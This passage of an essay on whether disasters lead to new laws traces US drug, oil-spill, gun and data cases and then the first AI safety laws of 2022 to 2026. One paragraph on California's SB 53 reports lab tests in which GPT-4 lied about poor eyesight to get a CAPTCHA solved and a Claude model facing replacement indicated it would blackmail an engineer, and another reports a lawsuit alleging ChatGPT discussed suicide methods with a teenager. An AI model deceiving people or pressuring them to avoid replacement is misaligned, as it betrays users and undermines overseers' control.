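The scandal and a national reform of local government both contributed to the Board's abolition. While the Royal Commission was still preparing its hearings, the government announced elected county councils for the whole country, and the Local Government Act 1888 gave London one. The new London County Council was due to take over on 1 April 1889. In March the Board insisted on awarding the contract for a tunnel under the Thames at Blackwall at its final meeting, although the council had asked it not to. The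 council appealed to the government, which abolished the Board on 21 March, eleven days early.

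## Later disasters: which ones changed the law

London's main drainage Act followed the foul summer of 1858, but no such law followed in 1857, when the smell also reached Parliament. Later disasters have been just as uneven in their effects. The United States is a good place to compare them because Congress keeps a record of the bills it fails to pass, so we can see which proposals lawmakers already had when a disaster came.

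According to Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars of regulation commonly say that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They quote Lawrence Rothenberg's summary of this "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event shows the public what an unregulated market can do, and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. Carpenter and Sin study the US drug law of 1938, a standard example of the narrative.

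### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the drug law of 1938

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, an American company could legally sell a poisonous medicine if it had its stated strength and the label was not false. In the spring of 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, set up a group to write a stronger law. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the group's bill that June and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

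The fullest account of what happened next is Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Cavers, a law professor, had helped draft the bill, and he warned readers that he was a biased judge. He describes three disputes that delayed the bill for years. The makers of patent medicines wanted to stop officials from seizing a product in many places at once. Apple growers wanted the courts to be able to overrule the government's limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on fruit. The third dispute was about advertising, which the Federal Trade Commission already regulated and the bill would have put under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

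The dispute over advertising hurt the bill most. By June 1936 each house had passed a version, and Copeland proposed a compromise that gave the FDA control only over advertising that affected health. The House rejected it by 190 to 70, after one member asked his colleagues whether they wanted to hand enforcement to Tugwell. Sam Rayburn, the majority leader, complained that nobody had lobbied harder on any bill in his 23 years in Congress than the members of the Trade Commission had on this one. As in London, two public bodies were fighting over a power, and their dispute held up the rest of the plan.

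In 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chemist found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. The American Medical Association heard of the first deaths on 11 October. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the drug, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

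Those six gallons killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. Wax, in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), gives 105 deaths, while Cavers, writing soon afterwards, was sure of only 73 and thought there might be more than 90. The FDA could legally seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which means a solution in alcohol, when it contained no alcohol; selling it as a "solution" would have been legal.

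That autumn, in a short session of Congress, Copeland introduced a separate bill to prohibit the sale of a new drug across state lines unless the Secretary of Agriculture had found it "not unsafe". None of his earlier bills had included such a rule. Cavers thought the deaths might well have happened even if Congress had passed one of those bills, since they would have let officials seize a dangerous medicine only after it was on sale. The main bill included a milder version of the rule. It required manufacturers to send the government reports of their safety tests, and let them begin selling after 60 days, which officials could extend to 180, unless the Secretary refused. President Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports of deaths.

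The deaths plainly produced the new-drug clause, but it is less certain that they produced the Act. The Senate had already passed versions of the bill in 1935 and March 1937, before the disaster. *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973), written for the research service of Congress, is therefore wrong to say that Congress took no action towards a new law until the disaster. Cavers says there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. The industries had enough friends in Congress to kill the bill, but feared customers would then wonder what they were hiding, so they concentrated on narrowing it.

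Ballentine writes that the deaths hastened the Act, and they probably did. But in March 1938, five months after the poisonings, Congress also finished work on a different bill, which strengthened the Trade Commission's control over the advertising of food, drugs and cosmetics. Cavers considered this his side's greatest defeat. The poisonings evidently had not persuaded Congress to trust the FDA with advertising. The new measure also settled the quarrel that had sunk the 1936 bill, and the House passed the main bill less than three months later.

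The deaths did not noticeably restrain the apple growers either. They got a House committee to add a clause that let any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. The Secretary of Agriculture wrote that he would rather keep the 1906 Act than accept the clause. The House passed the bill with the clause intact, and House and Senate negotiators then softened it.

The 1938 case also involved little of the public outcry on which the tragedy narrative depends. Newspapers and radio stations carried warnings about the medicine, and the mother of a dead child wrote to Roosevelt asking him to prevent such sales. But Cavers could find only one front-page story about the bill in *The New York Times* in five years, and that was about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the Act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask about the bill's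 progress. Cavers blamed newspapers that were afraid of losing advertising. The crisis seems to have influenced a few dozen people in Washington who already knew the bill well.

The clause those people wrote has had critics ever since. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, published in January 2026, argues that lawmakers hastily accepted animal testing as the way to tell whether a drug is poisonous, and that medicine has been stuck with a poor predictor of human reactions for almost ninety years. The complaint is hard to sustain for this drug, since Ballentine says a few simple animal tests would have exposed the poison. Cavers's own summary of the clause mentions reports of safety investigations and does not specify animals. The article is more persuasive about how long such rules last. Congress wrote the clause to prevent another Elixir Sulfanilamide,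 and it became the starting point for testing every new drug.

### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

In April 1961, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee introduced a bill to make medicines cheaper. It would have required drug companies to license their patents to competitors after three years and given the government more control over the industry. The bill did not win enough support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*.

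Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Taken early in pregnancy, it could cause severe malformations, and thousands of children were born with them. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Under the 1938 Act, the application would have taken effect automatically if the FDA had done nothing, but the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept sending it back as incomplete. She had still not approved it when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961.

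Ballentine credits the 1938 clause with saving the country from a greater tragedy. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, which is hostile to drug regulation, objects that the FDA's reviewers had no reason at the time to suspect birth defects, and that doctors in Germany and Australia made the connection. Both points can be true. The clause allowed Kelsey to withhold the drug while she waited for better evidence on other questions, and during that wait the evidence of birth defects arrived from abroad. A less stubborn reviewer might have approved the drug under the same clause.

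Some American women took it anyway, because the company had been distributing it to doctors as an experimental drug, which was legal. Lehnhard reports that the FDA traced 3,879 women of childbearing age who had received it, nine of whom gave birth to a malformed child. American newspapers began covering Kelsey's story in mid-July 1962, and President Kennedy signed the Drug Amendments on 10 October, less than three months later. For the United States this was largely a near miss, but Americans could see the full disaster in other countries.

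The crisis changed Kefauver's bill a good deal, and most of its provisions on prices disappeared. The final law required manufacturers to prove that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe. It also ended approval by default, so nobody could sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. Copeland's 1937 bill would have required explicit approval of this kind, but it took another crisis and 25 years for the requirement to become law.

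The Cato Institute argues that the main changes concerned whether drugs worked, which had nothing to do with thalidomide. It is right about that requirement, since thalidomide was an effective sedative, but it leaves out the new rules on experimental drugs. Before 1962 a company could send an untested drug to any qualified investigator if it labelled the drug as experimental, which is how thalidomide had reached American women. Afterwards the company had to give the FDA the results of earlier tests, including animal studies, and get signed promises from the doctors that they would supervise the drug's use and not pass it on. The doctors also had to assure the company that they would ask for patients' consent, with some exceptions.

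The amendments went beyond a repair that addressed the event to include a larger, unrelated reform. The FDA had its own reasons for wanting the larger reform. Its commissioner later told Congress that officials had already been considering whether a drug worked when they judged the safety of treatments for grave diseases, because some of those drugs were acceptable only if they saved lives. The amendments also applied the new standard to drugs that had come on the market since 1938. Lehnhard noted in 1973, eleven years later, that the review was still going on.

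### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been trying since the mid-1970s to write a single law on who should pay for oil spills. The House had passed bills more than once, but the two chambers could not agree on whether a federal law should override state laws, some of which set no limit on what a shipowner might owe. Shipowners and oil companies wanted one national limit. Senators from coastal states, including George Mitchell of Maine, who became majority leader in 1989, did not want to give up their states' stricter rules.

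Congress had even created a trust fund in 1986 to pay for cleaning up spills and compensating victims, but it had not passed the further law needed to collect or spend the money. London's Board of Works was in a similar position in 1856, with a duty to build sewers but no practical way to borrow for them.

President Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990, almost seventeen months after the spill, which was slow compared with the two drug laws. Neither chamber recorded a vote against the final text. Further accidents had helped to keep attention on oil spills. On 23 and 24 June 1989 three more ships spilled oil, off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and near Houston, and in February 1990 another tanker fouled the beaches of southern California. DeLeo and colleagues cite research on policy windows that open after repeated experience of a problem, and that research fits this case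 better than it fits the drug laws.

After the spill, Congress settled the old dispute in favour of the states, which kept the right to impose unlimited liability. It also raised the federal liability limit for large tankers from $150 to $1,200 per ton and put the trust fund into operation. New tankers had to have double hulls, and most single-hulled ones had to leave American waters by 2015. Operators had to prepare plans for a worst-case spill. One section barred the *Exxon Valdez* from Prince William Sound by banning any tanker that had spilled more than a million gallons since 22 March 1989.

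The liability rules and the fund came from the old bills, but the double-hull requirement owed much more to the accident. The *Exxon Valdez* had a single hull, and a second one would probably have reduced the spill without preventing it. It seems very unlikely that Congress would have imposed such an expensive requirement in 1988, before the accident.

### Sandy Hook and Equifax

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Federal law already required licensed gun dealers to check whether a buyer had a criminal record or another disqualification, but private sellers did not have to. In May 1999, a month after the shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, the Senate had voted by a one-vote margin to extend these checks to private sellers at gun shows, but the House had not agreed.

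Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed to extend the checks to gun shows and online sales, but not to sales between friends and relatives. Opinion polls found that around nine in ten Americans supported checks on all buyers. On 17 April 2013, four months after the shooting, 54 senators voted for the amendment and 46 against. It failed because Senate rules required 60 votes. Several states, including Connecticut and New York, tightened their own laws. Congress passed no significant gun law until June 2022, a month after a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, and that law did not require checks on all private sales.

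The Equifax case involved no deaths. Equifax is one of the three large companies that keep credit records on most American adults. On 7 September 2017 it announced that intruders had stolen personal data, including Social Security numbers. The total eventually reached about 147 million people, nearly half the population. Equifax had failed to install a security update available since March. Since a 2005 scandal at another data company, Congress had been considering national rules on data security and on when companies must tell people about a breach.

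No such law followed. Less than seven weeks after the announcement, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to cancel a regulation that would have made it easier for customers to sue financial companies as a group. In May 2018 Congress did make it free for people to freeze their credit records, which prevents a thief from opening an account in their name. This was a small part of a law meant mainly to relax the rules on banks. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims that federal agencies and states had made under existing laws.

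### What differed

| Event | Earlier proposal | What Congress did | Time from the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Food and drug bills, from 1933 | Passed a general law with a new clause on drug safety | 8½ months |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Kefauver's bill, from 1961 | Passed a revised bill without most of the price provisions | Under 3 months from the US press reports |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Spill liability bills, from the mid-1970s | Passed a general law and required double hulls | Almost 17 months |
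| Sandy Hook, 2012 | Checks at gun shows, from 1999 | Rejected wider checks | 4 months to the vote |
| Equifax, 2017 | Data security and breach bills, from 2005 | Made credit freezes free | 8½ months |

The amount of harm does not explain which disasters changed the law. Sandy Hook, which did not, killed 26 people, while the grounding of the *Exxon Valdez*, which did, killed nobody. Thalidomide also changed the law in the United States, though it harmed far fewer people there than in Germany. Having a proposal ready does not explain the difference either, because Congress had one in all five cases. A ready proposal was therefore not enough. It may still be necessary, but these cases cannot show whether it is, because none of them lacked one.

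Opponents of the Manchin-Toomey amendment correctly argued that wider background checks would not have stopped the Sandy Hook gunman, because he used weapons his mother had bought legally. But Congress required proof that drugs worked after thalidomide, even though that requirement would not have stopped thalidomide. A poor fit between the event and the remedy gives opponents a good argument, but they still need enough votes to block the remedy.

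The opponents' fallback position seems to matter more. In the 1930s the drug and food companies expected a law and worked to weaken it. By 1989 shipowners already faced unlimited liability in some states, so blocking a federal law would not have protected them from it. Gun-rights organisations were content with the law as it stood in 2012, so any delay in voting on a new one helped them.

The Equifax breach raised almost the same question as the oil bills, whether a federal law should override state laws. Business groups wanted a national standard mainly to replace dozens of state laws, while consumer advocates preferred the state laws to a weak national one. Each side preferred no federal law to the other side's version, and the breach did not change that. The oil spill in Alaska may have made it harder to argue that the state should have less power over tankers. No state had an equivalent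 case for power over Equifax, and most of the 147 million people affected never found out whether anyone had misused their data.

This explanation would have seemed less obvious beforehand. It is based on five well-known cases, and someone who chose five others could reach a different conclusion.

### Counting the disasters that changed nothing

Choosing cases because a law followed creates a problem that adding more such cases cannot solve. In an invented example, 100 bills have stalled in a legislature. Over the next two years, disasters related to the subjects of 40 of those bills occur.

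| Stalled bills | Became law within two years | Did not | Share that became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with a related disaster | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| 60 without one | 12 | 48 | 20% |

A historian who collects laws that followed disasters will find eight, each with a stalled bill, a shocking event and a quick vote. All eight stories are accurate, but disasters made no difference in this legislature. Only one in five disasters led to a law, and the same share of bills passed without one, 12 out of 60. If only three of those 60 bills had passed, their share would have been 5 percent, and a disaster would have made a bill four times as likely to pass. The historian would find the same eight stories in either case, so the stories alone can't show whether disasters help bills pass.

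Estimating the effect of disasters therefore requires looking at disasters that changed nothing and laws that passed without a disaster. Adding Sandy Hook and Equifax to three successes shows that a disaster can fail to change the law, but these five cases are not enough to estimate how often that happens. London presents the same problem, since people remember the summer of 1858 largely because the sewers got built, though the London record does include some of the failures, such as 1857.

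It is also hard to decide what counts as a law that followed a disaster. *Policy Shock*, a 2017 book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, found that responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to much tighter rules. Free credit freezes could go in either column of the table.

The broadest attempt to count both kinds of outcome is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021). The study compared 85 countries over eight years to see whether those with more natural disasters, or worse ones, made more progress in policies to reduce disaster risk. It measured severity by deaths, economic losses and the number of people affected. Neither the number of events nor their severity was generally associated with better policy. Uppsala University quotes Nohrstedt as saying that a country's tendency to change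 also did not depend on its level of development or on the type of disaster.

This is the strongest evidence that disasters do not routinely produce reform, but it is weaker evidence about any single event. The policy scores relied on governments' own reports to the United Nations, and a national score could easily miss one important law. Eight years is also a short period, given that the United States took about fifteen to agree on oil spill legislation. Floods and earthquakes may be a poor guide to disasters caused by a company, because they usually have no manufacturer to blame.

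Research on 549 cities, published in 2022, had more mixed results. In countries with more capacity to adapt, cities that had suffered larger economic losses from a disaster took more action against that kind of disaster and prepared more for disasters in general. Deaths had little effect. Where disasters became more frequent, cities did less about hazards that had not struck recently, so a city that has just been flooded may neglect to prepare for a heatwave. Parts of the American laws were similarly narrow, such as the section of the Oil Pollution Act that applied to practically one ship.

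Sandy Hook is easier to compare with similar events, because the United States has had many mass shootings and each state makes its own gun laws. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) compared states before and after shootings over 25 years. A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the state by about 15 percent in the following year, but had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened restrictions. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, it increased the number of laws that loosened them. Lawmakers who believed that armed citizens prevent massacres also had proposals ready, and the shooting gave them a reason to act. The laws that follow a crisis therefore depend partly on who is in office when it happens.

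Birkland's earlier book, *After Disaster* (1997), examined why some kinds of disaster lead to more policy change than others. It compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using several decades of testimony to congressional committees. A community of engineers and earth scientists used each new earthquake to press for safer buildings and better research. Hurricanes did damage far more often, but no comparable group campaigned after them, so the hearings were mostly about relief. Environmental organisations mobilised after oil spills. In nuclear power, two entrenched sides drew opposite lessons from the same accident.

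The comparison has a great advantage over a collection of famous laws because it includes many events that led to no new law. But it covers only four kinds of disaster, so it cannot separate the effect of an organised group from other differences between them, such as the days of warning people get before a hurricane but not before an earthquake. Testimony also measures what Congress discussed rather than what it enacted.

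A disaster also competes with other news for attention. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied whether news coverage made the US government more likely to send help, using about 5,000 natural disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002. Worse disasters get both more coverage and more help. To isolate the effect of coverage, they used events unrelated to the victims' needs, such as the Olympic Games, and measured how much time the evening news gave to its biggest stories. When other news was heavy, disasters got less coverage and their victims were less likely to receive American relief.

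That is unusually good evidence that attention itself has an effect, because the timing of earthquakes has nothing to do with the timing of the Olympics. But the decision they studied was much easier than passing a law, since an official could approve emergency aid in days without the agreement of two chambers and an affected industry. Equifax made its announcement three days before Hurricane Irma reached the Florida mainland, which can't have helped anyone who wanted a data-security law. But Sandy Hook dominated the news for weeks, and the gun bill that followed still fell six votes short.

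Politicians may also have little to gain from preventing the next disaster. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but made no detectable gain where it had spent more on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage, and concluded that governments spend too little on prevention because voters do not reward it.

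The free credit freezes after the Equifax breach look like this kind of politics, since they gave worried people something to use at once but did little to make the data more secure. But laws that restrain a company may work differently from spending on flood defences. Such laws cost the Treasury little, and voters may enjoy seeing a culprit punished even if they would never notice that a disaster had been prevented.

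## November 2022 to June 2026: what prompted the first AI rules

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT, a website where anybody could type a question and get a fluent answer from a language model. By one estimate it had 100 million users two months later. No disaster like those that led to the American drug laws followed, but within about a year European lawmakers had agreed on binding rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT, and 28 countries had signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models.

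### ChatGPT and the EU AI Act

The European Commission had proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The proposal regulated AI according to its use, so software that ranked job applicants faced strict rules and a spam filter faced almost none. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which could do both tasks.

The EU's national governments had begun to fill this gap before ChatGPT existed. They were discussing general-purpose AI by late 2021, and on 6 December 2022 they adopted a joint position that covered it. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, too recently for them to have drafted the position in response. They left most of the details for the Commission to settle later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, when it voted for separate duties on the developers of large models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding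 duties, but they lost most of that argument in December, when negotiators agreed the final terms.

Under the Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it works and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of those models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, the duties on developers of general-purpose models applied a year later, and the power to fine them was due to start in August 2026.

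The AI Act would very likely have passed without ChatGPT, but with weaker rules on general-purpose models or none. ChatGPT probably affected the Act in the same way that Elixir Sulfanilamide affected the American drug law of 1938.

Of the early government actions on AI, Italy's came closest to being a response to an incident. In March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the payment details of a small share of subscribers. Eleven days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the leak among other concerns. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it at the end of April, after giving users more information and more control over their data. The authority could act that fast because it used a privacy law that had applied since 2018.

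### Promises and institutes

Britain and the United States had no comparable bill under way when ChatGPT appeared, and most of what they produced was voluntary. The British government said in March 2023 that it did not plan a new AI law. In November it held a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration put no obligations on companies. The British and American governments each set up an AI safety institute to test new models, but neither institute could compel a developer to hand a model over.

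In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House they would test their models before release. President Biden added one binding rule that October, through an executive order requiring developers to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025. The institutes survived, as Downs would have expected of bodies created while interest was high, though both governments renamed them in 2025, dropping the word "safety".

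The promises later helped lawmakers. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. When California made such frameworks compulsory in 2025, one reason its legislature gave was that the major developers already wrote them, but not consistently enough. The voluntary agreements did what Kingdon calls "softening up". They made the proposal easier to accept, because by then few companies could say that it was unworkable.

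### California's vetoed bill

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Under the bill, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer had to be able to shut a model down completely before starting to train it. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. From 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year.

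The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and required owners of large computing clusters to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the next bill, gives the earlier bill's maximum penalties as 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat offence. For the cheapest model the earlier bill covered, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

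The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, despite resistance from much of Silicon Valley. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, names OpenAI among the opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He wanted rules based on more evidence, but he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting.

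Newsom's complaint about expensive models does not explain his veto very well, because a year later he signed a law that used the same 10^26 threshold and also limited its main duties to rich companies. The vetoed bill and the law differ much more in what they require. His argument about evidence was stronger, since in 2024 nobody could point to a critical harm that a frontier model had caused. Nobody could in 2025 either, but by then he had a report from experts he had chosen.

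### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group led by the academics and policy specialists Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes how the state should regulate frontier models. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting. Wiener, who had introduced SB 53 that January, rewrote it to follow the group's advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

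No incident prompted SB 53. In its findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature credits the experts' report and testimony at hearings, which it says reflected advances in what models could do. The committee supported its case largely with laboratory results. In one test, GPT-4 told a human worker it had poor eyesight so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. In another, a Claude model that had learned it was about to be replaced indicated it would blackmail the engineer responsible. The committee acknowledged that these were experiments and that experts disagreed about the danger. These results are warning signs in AI Impacts' sense, and lawmakers learned of them because developers and researchers chose to publish them.

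The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report them.

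SB 53 left out nearly everything in the first bill that could have stopped a release, including the ban on unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, the Board and the audits. The legislature also weakened SB 53 before passing it. An earlier draft required audits from 2030, applied its main duties to companies with $100 million in revenue instead of $500 million, and set a maximum penalty of $10 million instead of $1 million. For the smallest company subject to the penalty, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or report what the law requires, making false statements, or not following its own framework. A developer that caused a catastrophe while following a poor framework might owe nothing under SB 53, though victims could still sue under other laws.

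The definition of an incident also narrowed. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report a model that acted without a user's request if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly limits reports to incidents that cause a death, an injury or more than $1 billion in damage, although it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A model could therefore get out of control and do a few million dollars of damage without its developer having to report it.

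The committee called this "a very light-touch approach" and noted that the bill set no standard for what a framework had to contain. Disraeli's bill of 1858 similarly avoided a dispute by leaving the Board to choose the outfalls. But the Board had a legal duty to clean up the Thames in London, whereas SB 53 does not say how safe a model must be. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, supported SB 53, but several business groups still opposed it or asked for more changes.

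### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still considering SB 53. This version was close to SB 1047. It banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that it also required annual safety reviews and incident reports within 72 hours, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

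Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her amendments as a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders first refused and then strengthened. She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

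New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's law so closely that its findings, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), like California's, praise AI for its help with wildfire forecasting. New York kept the 72-hour deadline and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments cut the penalties by nine-tenths. The amendments also removed the ban on dangerous releases.

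Illinois legislators passed SB 315 on 29 May 2026, eight days after the state Senate first approved it. The bill dated from January 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026) records that a Senate amendment had replaced its entire text. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The legislature passed the bill before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June and the Hugging Face break-in in July, so neither event can have prompted the law.

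| Measure | Who it covers | Deadline to report an incident | Maximum penalty | Independent audit | Ban on dangerous releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | 72 hours | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training computation | Yearly from 2026 | Yes |
| SB 53, signed 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | 15 days | $1 million | No | No |
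| RAISE Act, as passed June 2025 | Much as SB 1047 | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as amended 2026 | As SB 53 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No | No |
| SB 315, signed 2026 | As SB 53 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Yearly from 2028 | No |

Illinois brought back the independent audit that California had dropped eight months earlier. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor with no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements and has adequate internal controls, which is far short of certifying that a model is safe. The duty to have a framework does not start in Illinois until 2028. Still, the audit returned without a disaster, which suggests that a provision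 one legislature drops can remain available to the next.

Governors in all three states justified acting partly on the grounds that the federal government had not. Newsom wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach might be warranted "absent federal action by Congress". Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar laws but were unwilling, according to the Daily Herald. This sequence looks like ordinary legislative work, in which a strong bill failed, experts drafted a weaker version and other states copied it. New capabilities kept the subject on the agenda, but it is hard to find one that changed a vote.

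### Companion chatbots and the deaths of young users

Sewell Setzer, 14, took his own life in Florida in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. The public heard little about his death until October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Adam Raine, 16, died in California in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in them.

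| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies |
| 22 October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI |
| January 2025 | Senator Steve Padilla introduces SB 243 in California |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
| 9 May 2025 | Hochul signs a New York budget that contains rules for AI companions |
| 26 August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | California's legislature passes SB 243 |
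| 16 September 2025 | Garcia and Raine's father testify to a US Senate subcommittee |
| 13 October 2025 | Newsom signs SB 243 |
| 28 October 2025 | US senators introduce a bill to keep AI companions away from minors |

New York's law requires companies to look for signs that a user is considering suicide and refer that person to a crisis service. They must also remind users at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. SB 243 has similar rules, but it requires the regular reminders only for users the company knows to be minors, and it restricts sexual material for those users. It also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. SB 53 gives injured people no such right. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking its safety rules, though employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a risk.

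These are the clearest cases before July 2026 of harm to identifiable people leading to American AI legislation. Padilla cited Setzer's death in arguing for his bill, and Garcia campaigned for it. California's law came less than a year after her lawsuit, but more than nineteen months after the death. The lawsuit is the better date to count from because it turned a private loss into a visible incident by attributing the death to an AI system. The Senate hearing came too late to affect the votes in California.

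The deaths may still be given too much credit for prompting the rules. Campaigners for children's safety online had been winning state laws for years, so they had organisations, sympathetic legislators and drafts ready, much like the earthquake engineers in Birkland's study. A family that lost an adult to the same product might have found fewer allies.

The most restrictive proposal failed even though there were identifiable victims. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the company could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He thought the bill might amount to a total ban on minors using them. As with frontier models, he accepted rules about warnings and procedures but rejected one that could keep a product off the market. The laws also did not address the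 wider dangers of the most capable models.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

While the states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington tried to stop them. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, after state officials of both parties and campaigners for children objected. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December.

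President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened their federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. According to Route Fifty, she wrote, "The federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI." An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needed a court or Congress to do it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that New York's separate reporting deadline added to the patchwork of state rules the administration was complaining about.

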